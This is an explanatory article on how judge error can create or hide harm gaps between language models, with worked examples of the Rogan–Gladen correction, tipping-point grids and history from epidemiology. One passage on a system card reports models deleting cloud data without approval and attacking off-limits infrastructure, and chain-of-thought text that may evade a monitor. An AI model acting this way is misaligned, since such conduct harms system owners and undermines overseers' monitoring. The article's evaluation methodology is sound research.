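# Tipping-point and probabilistic bias analysis for comparing harm rates between language models

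## How can a judge's mistakes create a harm gap between two models?

Tipping-point analysis and probabilistic bias analysis are statistical methods for checking if measurement errors could explain an apparent difference between two groups. Epidemiologists and medical statisticians developed them for studies of disease, where a diagnosis or a hospital record may be wrong. The same problem arises when AI developers compare the safety of language models. In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst works out how large the errors would have to be to change the conclusion, and a probabilistic bias analysis adds an estimate of how likely errors of that size are.

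To compare the safety of two models, a developer usually sends both the same kinds of request, including requests for help with violence, fraud or self-harm, and counts the harmful responses from each. A test may produce many thousands of responses, and expert review is slow and expensive, so developers commonly use a judge, which is a language model or classifier that labels another model's responses harmful or harmless. OpenAI used "LLM-based grading models" to check GPT-5's responses against its content policies. The industry consortium MLCommons uses a group of automated evaluators in its public safety benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025), which grades models from Poor to Excellent by the percentage of responses the evaluators class as violating. *AILuminate* reports that evaluator error is the largest source of error observed so far.

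A judge that makes mistakes may still rank two models correctly. But if it makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's, it can create a gap in the measured harm rates where none exists, or hide a real one.

### Two kinds of mistake

A model's flag rate is the share of its responses that the judge labels harmful. Its true harm rate is the share that are harmful by a reference standard, normally expert judgment. The observed harm gap is the difference between two models' flag rates, and the true harm gap is the difference between their true harm rates.

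The judge can miss a harmful response or flag a harmless one. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a harmful response, and its false-positive rate is the probability that it flags a harmless one. Medical writers more often give the specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Columbia Public Health's teaching page *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification* calculates sensitivity and specificity from a two-by-two table of true status against measured status.

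*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports how one judge, GPT-4o-mini, performed on 200 responses that people had also labelled. The judge missed 13 of the 112 harmful responses, a sensitivity of 88%, and flagged 1 of the 88 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.1%. It agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. A judge with 1 miss and 13 false flags would have had the same agreement rate, but its false-positive rate of 15% would have made it nearly useless for assessing a model that seldom does harm. Agreement alone is therefore of little use in judging a harm comparison. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tested safety judges on 35,508 responses for a Chinese safety benchmark, reports the two error rates separately and finds that they differ substantially between judges.

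Differential error means that one judge has a different sensitivity, or a different false-positive rate, for each of the models under comparison.

### From the true harm rate to the flag rate, and back

Take any model, and write π for its true harm rate, Se for the judge's sensitivity on its responses and f for the judge's false-positive rate on them. A share π of the responses is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction Se of those. The remaining share, 1 − π, is harmless, and the judge flags a fraction f of those. Adding the correct flags to the false ones gives the flag-rate equation:

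flag rate = Se × π + f × (1 − π)

Researchers who count illnesses from diagnostic codes use the same equation. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* explains that the observed cases are the true cases the codes pick up plus the healthy people they wrongly include.

A judge's misses lower the flag rate and its false flags raise it. These errors cancel when the true harm rate equals f / (f + 1 − Se), where f is the share of harmless responses the judge flags and Se is the share of harmful responses it catches. This threshold follows from the analysis in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The flag rate overstates harm below the threshold and understates it above, so the direction of the bias depends on the model as well as the judge. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* concludes from 13 misses and one false flag that its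 judge under-reports harm for every training method in the study. At those error rates, the conclusion holds only for methods with a true harm rate above about 9%, because false flags would outnumber misses for a safer model. The 9% figure is shaky because it rests on a single false flag.

Solving the equation for π gives the correction:

π = (flag rate − f) / (Se − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges that label responses "correct" or "incorrect" rather than harmful or harmless.

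The correction works only if Se is greater than f, meaning the judge flags a larger share of harmful responses than of harmless ones. If the two are equal, the flag rate is the same whatever the true harm rate, and the formula divides by zero. If they are close, dividing by their small difference magnifies errors. For example, when Se − f is 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate causes an error of five points in the corrected rate.

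The result must also lie between 0 and 1, so the flag rate must lie between f and Se. A result outside that range means either that the assumed error rates do not fit the data or that chance has pushed a flag rate close to one of these limits past it. Lee and colleagues set interval limits below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. This is reasonable for reporting a rate, but it can hide a sign that the assumed f is wrong.

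If a judge flags nothing, the formula has nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations from a commercial transaction agent in which the judge raised no flags. The paper also estimates that the judge caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns. It concludes that a flag rate of zero from such a judge puts no bound on the true rate without independent human labels.

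### Two models, 2,000 responses each

Suppose a developer collects 2,000 responses from model A and 2,000 from model B. The judge flags 120 of A's responses (6%) and 60 of B's (3%), so the observed harm gap is 3 percentage points and the ratio is 2.0. If the two sets of responses are independent samples, the ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 4.3 points for the gap, and from about 1.5 to 2.7 for the ratio. Most readers would conclude that A is more harmful than B.

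Assume first that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 1% for both models. The corrected rates are then

A: (0.06 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 6.3%

B: (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 2.5%

The gap has grown to 3.8 points and the ratio to 2.5. Subtracting B's flag-rate equation from A's shows why. When Se and f are the same for both models, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by Se − f, which is 0.79 here. Shared error therefore shrinks a gap but doesn't create one, because if the true harm rates were equal, the flag rates would be equal too, apart from chance.

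Errors that a judge makes at the same rates for both models also distort the ratio of their harm rates. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation* gives an example in which the true event rates are 10% and 5%. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for everyone, the true ratio of 2 appears as 1.46. *AILuminate* bases most of its grades on the ratio between a model's score and that of a reference system. Its designers acknowledge that their evaluator has a high false-positive rate, but argue that the effect on grades is substantially reduced because the reference system's score has "the same bias". Yet on the benchmark's own scale a ratio of 2 earns a Fair and a ratio of 1.46 earns a Good, so the error rates in that example would raise a model by a whole grade even though they are the same for the reference system. The designers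 also assume that their evaluator's error rates are the same for both systems.

### When the false-positive rate differs

Now drop that assumption. Keep the sensitivity at 0.80 for both models and the false-positive rate at 1% for B, but let the judge wrongly flag 4.1% of A's harmless responses. A's corrected rate becomes

(0.06 − 0.041) / (0.80 − 0.041) = 2.5%

which is B's rate. The true harm gap is zero, and the judge's extra false flags account for all three points of the observed one. The expected counts, rounded to whole responses, show where the flags come from:

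| | Model A, f = 1% | Model A, f = 4.1% | Model B, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 127 | 50 | 51 |
| Harmful responses that the judge flags | 101 | 40 | 41 |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 19 | 80 | 19 |
| All flags | 120 | 120 | 60 |

Both columns for model A end in 120 flags, so nobody can tell from the flag counts alone which column is true.

A difference of 3.1 points in the false-positive rate has such a large effect because nearly all the responses are harmless. In the middle column, 1,950 responses are harmless and only 50 are harmful, and two in three of the judge's flags are false. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a study that planted faults in the work of medical AI agents, reports a similar pattern for the strongest judge it tested. If 1% of cases contained a fault, only 25% of that judge's warnings would be correct, rising to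 63% if 5% of cases did.

Differences in sensitivity can also mislead. If the judge missed a larger share of B's harmful responses than of A's, B would look safer than it is. Many other combinations of error rates would also make the gap in the example disappear.

A judge can have different false-positive rates for two models because each rate is an average over that model's harmless responses, and the models write different ones. Suppose model A refuses dangerous requests by explaining the danger at length, while model B refuses in one sentence. A judge that reacts to alarming vocabulary will flag more of A's refusals than B's. *Who Judges the Judges?* found that judges' errors varied across categories of harm, and that disagreement with the reference labels rose in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and category after the researchers transformed the queries. These results are evidence that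 errors vary with the material being judged, but only indirect evidence that they vary between models.

Researchers who assume equal error rates should therefore justify the assumption. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, a paper on planning studies with health databases, makes this point after giving the flag-rate equation for two groups with shared error rates. Without the assumption, a two-model comparison has four unknown error rates instead of two. If the assumption is wrong, the corrected difference can even have the wrong sign. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed this with two models that answered exam questions. Correcting both with one shared set of error rates gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive.

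OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a comparison with the same structure as the example. OpenAI ran Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 simulated coding tasks, and an automated monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73. The monitor judged each model by its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and OpenAI also reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor therefore missed a larger share of Astra's misaligned actions, some of the apparent improvement reflects the monitor's errors. This is an inference from two separate findings, and tests of what the models did also favour Astra. In one set of very hard hacking tasks, Sol attacked off-limits infrastructure in 55% of runs and Astra in none.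 But the gap in the simulation is 39 flags, or 0.07% of the tasks, which is small enough that a slight difference between the models in either error rate could matter.

### Why more responses do not help

The confidence interval in the running example, 1.7 to 4.3 points, would exclude zero even if the true gap were zero and the judge's mistakes had produced the observed one. The interval covers only sampling error, which is how much the observed gap would vary if the developer drew fresh responses from the same two models and gave them to the same judge. A judge that wrongly flags 4.1% of A's harmless responses in the first sample will wrongly flag about 4.1% of them in the next.

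Ten times as many responses, 20,000 from each model, would narrow the interval to about 2.6 to 3.4 points, and 200,000 from each would narrow it to about 2.9 to 3.1. The interval would stay centred on 3 because the differential error adds 3 points at any sample size. The extra responses only make the estimate of the difference in flag rates more precise, and in this version of the example the judge's errors cause that entire difference. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, from the European Union's food-safety agency (EFSA), likewise distinguishes random errors, which larger studies reduce, from systematic errors, which would be present "even in an infinitely large study".

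Simulations show that systematic error can make a confidence interval miss the true value. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* simulated data in which an exposure had no effect on an outcome but a third factor weakly influenced both. As the sample grew, the confidence interval narrowed around a relative risk above 1, although the true value was 1. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on 1,000 responses, repeating the simulation 10,000 times for each of 21 true accuracy rates. The ordinary 95% interval around the raw score should have contained the true rate in 95% of runs, but it almost never did except at a few values of the true rate.

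A narrow interval is therefore a reason to be more suspicious of the judge, since sampling error is no longer the main thing that could be wrong. *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* argues that in pesticide research, bias analysis is most valuable when the conventional interval is narrow, because such results look like a sufficient basis for action. *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* (Lash, Fox and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from another field. By the early 2000s, more than a dozen studies had linked household electromagnetic fields to childhood leukaemia, and pooling them gave a relative risk with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 2.3. Some groups called for costly remedies such as moving power lines. When researchers allowed for systematic error as well as chance, the credible range could easily include no effect.

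## What is quantitative bias analysis, and what carries over from epidemiology?

Quantitative bias analysis is a family of methods for estimating how far, and in which direction, systematic error has moved a study's result. It includes tipping-point analysis and probabilistic bias analysis, and the researchers who re-examined the leukaemia studies used it. Most medical papers discuss systematic error without quantifying it. In the preface to their textbook, *Applying Quantitative Bias Analysis to Epidemiologic Data*, Lash, Fox and Fink (2009) complain that authors list it among a study's limitations, often with reasons why it should cause little concern. A bias analyst instead writes an equation for the error, such as the flag-rate equation, supplies values for the bias parameters (the quantities the study did not measure), and recalculates the result. For a judge, the bias parameters are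 its sensitivity and its false-positive rate on each model's responses.

### Origins in medicine

Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, published an early example in 1946. He used invented figures to show that two unrelated diseases can appear linked in hospital records. Each disease gives a person a separate chance of admission, so people with both are more likely to be in hospital than people with only one. Anyone who knows the admission rates can calculate the size of the false link.

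The best-known early case came in 1959, when Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered the claim that smoking might not cause lung cancer. According to that claim, a genetic factor could make people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to the disease. Suppose this is true and smoking itself is harmless. Let the factor multiply the risk of lung cancer by k, and let a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers carry it. The relative risk for smokers is then

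(1 + p₁(k − 1)) / (1 + p₀(k − 1))

If a third factor multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k and is present in a proportion p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers, the risk ratio it produces on its own can never exceed k or p₁/p₀. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so to explain the whole difference, the factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers and raise the risk at least ninefold. Nobody knew of a factor like that, and later genetic and twin studies supported Cornfield's conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer. His argument is an early tipping-point analysis. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative bias analysis methods for summary level epidemiologic data*, traced 15 of 29 published methods for unmeasured third factors back to Cornfield's paper and a 1966 paper by Irwin Bross.

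Cornfield's argument deals with one source of error. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland developed multiple-bias modelling to handle several at once, and illustrated it with the leukaemia studies in a 2005 paper. That year Matthew Fox, Timothy Lash and Greenland also published an automated method for correcting yes-or-no variables that are sometimes wrong, as a judge's labels are. Their program draws sensitivities and specificities at random, corrects the data with each draw and collects the results. Earlier analysts had often used one fixed pair of values. According to Columbia Public Health, correcting with a single pair treats it as the most plausible one, so the corrected result gives as much false confidence as the original. The 2009 textbook came with free spreadsheets and software, and Fox, MacLehose and Lash have since published *SAS and R code for probabilistic quantitative bias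 analysis*.

### Four kinds of analysis

Lash and colleagues list four kinds, which differ in what the analyst supplies and what comes out:

| Kind | Values for the bias parameters | Sources of error | Result | Includes chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One fixed value each | One at a time | One corrected estimate | Usually not |
| Multidimensional | Several values each | One at a time | A range of corrected estimates | No |
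| Probabilistic | A probability distribution each | One at a time | A distribution of corrected estimates | Yes |
| Multiple-bias | A probability distribution each | Several together | A distribution of corrected estimates | Yes |

The running example was a simple analysis because it used a single value, 4.1%, for the judge's false-positive rate on model A. A multidimensional analysis would try several values. With the other error rates unchanged, false-positive rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% on model A give corrected gaps of 3.8, 2.6, 1.4 and 0.1 percentage points. These results show how much the corrected gap depends on the assumed rate, but they don't establish which rate is right. Tipping-point analysis starts from a corrected gap of zero and solves for the error rates that would produce it. Lash and colleagues call this target-adjustment sensitivity analysis and recommend it only for narrow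 purposes.

Greenland (2014), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Bias Analysis*, shows what probability distributions add, using a study that compared 775 infants who died of sudden infant death syndrome with 797 who did not. Mothers who recalled taking antibiotics in pregnancy had higher odds of losing the child (odds ratio 1.42, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.83). If an unmeasured factor had multiplied the true odds ratio by between 0.80 and 1.33, dividing 1.42 by those limits would give corrected estimates from 1.07 to 1.78. These are all above 1, but the range does not account for random error.

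One way to include chance is to stretch the confidence interval by the worst bias in each direction, which gives 0.83 to 2.29. Greenland points out that this overstates the uncertainty, because chance and bias are seldom both extreme and are as likely to offset each other as to add up. The probabilistic version treats 0.80 and 1.33 as the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a prior for the bias. On the logarithmic scale, the variance is then 0.0168 for bias and 0.0164 for chance. Adding the two and shifting the estimate by the average bias gives an interval of 0.96 to 1.97. Unlike the original interval, this one includes 1, and slightly more than half of its variance comes from bias, which the original left out.

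The leukaemia studies needed multiple-bias analysis because families who took part may have differed from those who declined, the exposure was hard to measure, and other causes of leukaemia may have been more common near power lines. Analysts usually correct for several errors in the reverse of the order in which they occurred, so they start with measurement error, which tends to occur last. The bias analysis widened the pooled interval of 1.3 to 2.3 in both directions, so that it could include both no effect and effects large enough to conflict with surveillance data on the disease. Lash and colleagues conclude that the pooled result deserved less weight in decisions about moving power lines. This conclusion is weaker than saying the fields are harmless, and it can also be a reason to collect better evidence.

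### When is a bias analysis worth doing?

Lash and colleagues consider a bias analysis unnecessary when a report only describes its data, or when its confidence interval is too wide to support a conclusion. It may also be unnecessary when an association is dramatic and consistent across studies, as with smoking and lung cancer. They call it advisable when a report draws causal conclusions from a less dramatic association, and essential when the report recommends action and plausible errors could change the decision. The need for a bias analysis can grow after publication if someone else uses a cautious paper to set policy.

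In the running example, a developer who publishes the flag rates of 6% and 3% as a record of the judge's labels is only describing data. Calling model A more harmful is a conclusion about the responses themselves, and a ratio of 2.0 is not large enough to rule out judge error. If the developer withholds model A because of the comparison, or advertises model B as the safer product, bias analysis is essential by this standard.

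### Translating the terms

Most of the vocabulary has a direct counterpart:

| Epidemiology | Comparison of two language models |
|---|---|
| Person | Response |
| Exposure, such as smoking | Model identity: A or B |
| Disease | Harmful response |
| Imperfect diagnosis | Judge's verdict |
| Reference diagnosis | Expert label |
| Risk difference | Harm gap |
| Outcome misclassification that differs by exposure | Differential error |
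| Internal validation study | Validation sample |

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a paper on testing changes to AI systems before release, similarly adapts ideas from clinical trials. It treats the new system as the treatment and the old one as the control, and defines the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each.

An evaluator knows which model wrote each response, so only the outcome is uncertain, whereas epidemiologists are often also unsure who was exposed to what. This makes the evaluator's problem simpler, but much of the medical literature addresses a different problem. Shi and colleagues found 57 methods that need only summary figures, such as 120 flags in 2,000 responses. Twenty of them deal with misclassification, but only six with misclassified outcomes, and only three of those six allow the errors to differ between groups. This shortage matters less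 because an analyst can apply the correction formula to each model separately.

Giving both models the same prompts makes the comparison resemble a randomised trial, since a difference in the requests cannot explain the gap. It does not protect against differential error. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) describes two ways in which such error distorts even randomised trials. First, knowing who received the treatment can affect what patients or assessors report, and a large review of clinical trials found bigger effects on subjective outcomes where such knowledge was possible. Second, the treatment can make the outcome easier or harder to detect. Similarly, when a developer compares models, hiding a model's name from the judge does not hide its writing style, and one model may express harmful content in a form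 that the judge tends to miss.

Differential error can arise even if the judge treats both models alike. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which examines judges of successive versions of AI agents, distinguishes being equally accurate for both versions on every task from having equal overall error rates for both. Neither implies the other. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful responses about weapons and 60% of those about fraud, whichever model wrote them. Models A and B receive the same prompts, but four in five of A's harmful responses concern weapons and four in five of B's concern fraud. The judge's sensitivity is then 88% for A and 67% for B. Evidence that a judge favors neither model is therefore not enough to justify applying the same correction to both.

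### What is easier with models, and what is harder

Evaluators of language models can obtain labels much more easily than epidemiologists can. Epidemiologists who want to check a questionnaire may have to ask participants for diaries or blood samples, and Lash and colleagues warn that people who agree are likely to differ from those who refuse. An evaluator can draw stored responses at random and have experts label them all. If the sample contains too few harmful responses, the evaluator can generate more responses.

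The evaluator can also send the same response to the judge again. Naboulsi (2026) did this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a study of how often language models invent sources, and used the repeated verdicts to measure the judge's errors. The judge searched the web to check whether each cited work existed. Its searches got worse during data collection, and it began to miss real works, which biased its verdicts towards fabrication. Naboulsi treated the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds and tested whether the decline affected some experimental conditions more than others, which would have made the error differential.

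Few medical tests change as much in the middle of a study as a judge can. The models being compared also change, so even a fixed judge may have different error rates on the next release. This makes it risky to borrow error rates from earlier work, as epidemiologists commonly do. *A systematic review of quantitative bias analysis applied to epidemiological research* (Petersen, Ranker and colleagues, 2021) found that where authors gave a source for their bias parameters, 48% had taken them from the literature and 29% from validation within the study. A published sensitivity for a hospital's diagnostic codes may stay useful for years, but a judge's sensitivity measured on last year's model may not apply to this year's, because the new model may write different responses.

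Harm is also harder to define than most diseases. A biopsy can usually settle whether a tumour is malignant, but two experts may disagree about whether an explanation of lock-picking is harmful, and a change of policy can change the answer. The correction formula treats the expert labels as correct. Lash and colleagues say that even in medicine it is often unreasonable to assume that validation data are unbiased. Naboulsi had only one person label the validation responses, and acknowledges that this left no way to measure disagreement between labellers.

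### How often do researchers use these methods?

Bias analysis is still uncommon in epidemiology. Petersen and colleagues found 238 applications published between 2006 and 2019, and the number rose over time. Investigators used a quarter of them to find how much bias would move the estimate to no effect, and 57% were probabilistic. Most accounted for neither several sources of error together nor correlations between errors. In 60% of the analyses the correction changed the estimate by more than 10%, yet 63% of the investigators kept their original interpretation. A 10% change need not overturn a conclusion, so some of them were probably right. But the figures are also consistent with authors adding a bias analysis after they have made up their minds.

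Lack of software is no longer a strong reason to skip bias analysis. Shi and colleagues found code or tools with 22 of the 53 articles they reviewed, and Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues (2025) review the available programs in *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*. Brown (2024) reports in *Core concepts in pharmacoepidemiology* that several recent guidelines for population studies of medicines also include bias analysis.

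AI evaluation is further behind. As of December 2026, no published comparison of language models' harm rates appears to include a full bias analysis, with priors for the judge's error rates on each model. The closest to one is *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks in 32 models. It ran 10,000 simulations of judge error and found that the error added at most 1.5 percentage points of uncertainty to any model's harm rate. But the simulations used the same judge error rates for all 32 models, so they could not show how differential error would affect the ranking. Fiedler let the judge's accuracy differ between models, but only in simulations and on exam questions. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closest to Cornfield's reasoning, in a study of whether refusals drive users away from a chatbot. Kireyev calculates how strongly a hidden factor would have to raise the odds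 of a refusal to overturn each estimate, but this calculation doesn't account for judge error.

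## How different must the judge's error rates be to explain the gap away?

A tipping-point analysis is easier to start than a full bias analysis because it needs no priors. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, a paper on missing data, suggests it for researchers who would struggle to quantify the unknowns in advance.

### The equation for a false gap

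Let both models have the same true harm rate, π. Write Se_A and f_A for the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on model A's responses, and Se_B and f_B for the same rates on model B's. Subtracting B's flag-rate equation from A's then gives

observed gap = (Se_A − Se_B) × π + (f_A − f_B) × (1 − π)

The true gap is zero, so everything on the right-hand side is judge error. The first term comes from the judge catching a larger share of A's harmful responses, and the second comes from it wrongly flagging a larger share of A's harmless ones.

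The error rates must also reproduce the two flag rates in the running example, 6% and 3%. Correcting each flag rate has to yield the same π, so a tipping point is any set of error rates for which

(0.06 − f_A) / (Se_A − f_A) = (0.03 − f_B) / (Se_B − f_B)

This is one equation with four bias parameters. An analyst can choose three and solve for the fourth, so the tipping points form a surface.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how close a judge is to that surface. In the earlier case where f_A was 4.1%, the judge labelled 95.5% of A's responses and 98.5% of B's correctly, or 97% overall, yet its errors created the entire gap. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) takes from epidemiology the general point that the bias in a comparison depends on the difference in signed error between the groups, not on pooled accuracy. For a harm judge, the signed error is the flag rate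 minus the true harm rate, so false flags raise it and misses lower it.

In Fiedler's exam-question data, a judge's errors left one comparison correct and reversed another. When judging answers to engineering questions, Gemma 4 31B underestimated the accuracy of both models being compared by roughly the same amount, so the comparison came out right, but "only by luck". On law questions, it overestimated both models by different amounts, and the raw comparison put the less accurate model slightly ahead, although the other was 2.6 points more accurate.

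### How many extra false flags would it take?

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 on both models. The first term of the gap equation disappears, and the difference between the false-positive rates must equal the observed gap divided by 1 − π:

| f_B | True harm rate of both models | f_A at the tipping point | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.1 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 3.1 |
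| 2% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 3.0 |
| 3% | 0% | 6.0% | 3.0 |

If the judge is equally sensitive for both models, its false-positive rates must differ by at least as much as the flag rates do to explain the gap away. The required difference stays close to the observed 3-point gap because nearly all the responses are harmless.

If experts establish that f_A is below 3%, false positives alone cannot explain the whole gap, regardless of how the judge labels B's responses. Three false flags in a random sample of 300 harmless responses from A would be just enough to show this, because the 95% confidence interval would end slightly below 3%.

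### How many missed harms would it take?

Now suppose the judge's false-positive rate is 1% for both models but its sensitivity differs between them. If the judge catches 80% of A's harmful responses, A's true harm rate is 6.3%, or 127 responses, of which the judge flagged 101. For B to be equally harmful, it must also have produced 127 harmful responses, and the judge must have flagged only 41 of them, a sensitivity of about 33%. Even if the judge caught all of A's harmful responses, it would have to miss about 59% of B's.

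A 3-point difference in the false-positive rate is enough to explain the gap away because the gap equation gives false positives much more weight than sensitivity when harm is rare. At a true harm rate of 2.5%, a one-point difference in the false-positive rate adds 0.97 points to the gap, 39 times as much as the 0.025 points added by a one-point difference in sensitivity. The two weights are equal when half the responses are harmful, as might happen in a test that uses prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and sensitivity matters more above that level.

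A one-point difference in the false-positive rate matters more than a one-point difference in sensitivity, but sensitivity has far more room to vary. Here f_B cannot exceed 3%, whereas the judge's sensitivity on B could be anything from 3% to 100%. A judge could plausibly catch 80% of one model's harmful responses and 60% of the other's. That difference could not create the gap alone, but it would reduce the number of extra false flags needed to explain it.

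### Drawing the surface

A grid shows how the two kinds of error combine. Each cell below gives the value of f_A at which the true gap would be zero, if the judge's sensitivity on A is 80%:

| | Se_B = 95% | Se_B = 80% | Se_B = 60% | Se_B = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_B = 0% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| f_B = 1% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| f_B = 2% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| f_B = 3% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

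In the top right cell, the judge makes no false flags. It catches twice as large a share of A's harmful responses as of B's, which is enough to make A's flag rate double B's. If its sensitivity on B were any lower, A would be the less harmful model. The bottom row does not vary because all of B's flags are false there and neither model has produced any harmful responses, so sensitivity makes no difference.

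The upper rows also show that the quick check (f_A below 3%) is reliable only if the judge catches about the same share of each model's harmful responses. If it catches 60% of B's harmful responses and wrongly flags none of B's harmless ones, an f_A of 2.1% would be enough to erase the gap.

A contour plot shows the corrected gap in finer detail. The analyst puts f_B on the horizontal axis and f_A on the vertical axis, holds the sensitivities fixed, calculates the corrected gap at each point and joins the points where it is equal. *Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification*, by Chu, Wang and colleagues, plots the corrected odds ratio this way, with sensitivity and specificity as the axes. Two axes are enough there because the paper assumes the same error rates in both groups. When the error rates can differ between two models, each pair of sensitivities needs a separate panel. Greenland warns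 that this kind of display becomes unwieldy with more than three bias parameters, which is one reason to move to a probabilistic analysis.

It helps to draw the diagonal where f_A equals f_B. Greenland argues that equal error rates are the right point of reference when the same method measures both groups, and that an analyst should not treat the rates as unrelated. With both sensitivities at 0.80, the contour for a true gap of zero runs about 3 points above the diagonal. The reader can then ask how far from the diagonal the judge is likely to be. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* splits the corresponding error in its own comparisons into a part due to the mix of tasks and a remainder specific to the agent.

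Shared error shrinks a gap, but *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008) shows by example that error rates close to the diagonal, where they are only approximately equal, do not always do so. The same can happen with a judge. Suppose the true harm rates are 3.5% for model A and 2.5% for model B, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both. With a shared false-positive rate of 1%, the observed gap would be 0.8 points, which understates the true gap of 1 point. With a true gap this small, raising only f_A to 1.3% would reverse the direction of the bias, giving an observed gap of about 1.1 points.

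A model's flag rate cannot be lower than the judge's false-positive rate on it, so the analyst should shade out the parts of the plot where the false-positive rate is above 6% for A or 3% for B. If f_B were 4%, correcting B's flag rate would produce a negative number of harmful responses. Greenland calls such combinations inadmissible. These limits could shift slightly because the flag rates are estimates. With 60 flags in 2,000 responses, B's long-run flag rate could be as high as about 3.8%.

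A probabilistic analysis often discards impossible combinations, but Lash and colleagues advise analysts to find out why they occur, because the cause may be poor prior information or an unrecognised problem in the data. Suppose an earlier validation study found that the judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses. That rate cannot apply to model B, because the judge flagged only 3% of B's responses. Either the judge has changed or B's harmless responses are easier to recognise, and either way the developer should hesitate to apply the 5% to model A.

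About a quarter of the possible area lies above the zero contour, where B would be the more harmful model. This does not mean there is a one-in-four chance that B is more harmful, because that would treat f_A values of 5.9% and 1% as equally likely, which someone who knew the judge probably wouldn't do.

### Targets other than zero

A conclusion can fail well before the true gap reaches zero. With a sensitivity of 0.80 for both models and a false-positive rate of 1% on B, raising f_A has these effects:

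| f_A | Corrected gap | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 3.8 points | Starting point: equal error rates |
| 1.7% | 3.0 points | The corrected gap equals the observed one |
| 2.8% | 1.6 points | The 95% confidence interval reaches zero |
| 3.3% | 1.0 point | A is 1 point more harmful than B |
| 4.1% | 0 | The models are equally harmful |

The confidence interval here reflects chance variation in the flags and treats the error rates as known.

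The relevant row depends on the claim or decision. A developer who reports a statistically significant difference should give the 2.8% figure. If the company's rule is to withhold a model more than 1 point worse than its predecessor, the relevant tipping point is 3.3%. Reporting only the 4.1% figure would make both conclusions seem more robust than they are.

Such tipping points can differ almost threefold on the same data, depending on the criterion. *The reporting phenotype of penile fracture after collagenase clostridium histolyticum*, a study of drug side effects, compared how often one feature appeared in two groups of injury reports from a US database. The researchers suspected that reports in one group sometimes omitted the feature, so they reclassified more and more of them as having it. After 14 changes, the difference was no longer significant in a simple test. After 20, the confidence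 interval for the adjusted odds ratio included 1. The raw proportions became equal after 35 changes, and the adjusted odds ratio itself reached 1 after 41.

The same counting works for a judge, and many readers will find it easier to follow than error rates. Suppose experts review all the flags in the running example, accept all 60 of B's and reject some of A's 120. Rejecting 37 of A's would bring zero into the ordinary confidence interval for the gap, and rejecting 60 would remove the gap. This method ignores harmful responses that the judge missed, so it tests only the effect of false positives.

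### When the flag rates are equal

Judge error can also hide a gap. Suppose the judge flags 3% of each model's responses, with a false-positive rate of 1% on both. If its sensitivity is 0.80 on A and 0.40 on B, the true harm rates are

A: (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 2.5%

B: (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.40 − 0.01) = 5.1%

Model B is twice as harmful as model A, although their flag rates are identical. A developer claiming that a new model is no worse than the old one should therefore choose a gap that would matter and calculate which judge error rates could hide it. For B to be 1 percentage point more harmful than A, the judge's sensitivity on B would have to be about 58% instead of 80%. Alternatively, with sensitivity at 80% for both models, its false-positive rate on B would have to be about 0.2% instead of 1%. Both differences are small enough that the developer would need evidence to rule them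 out.

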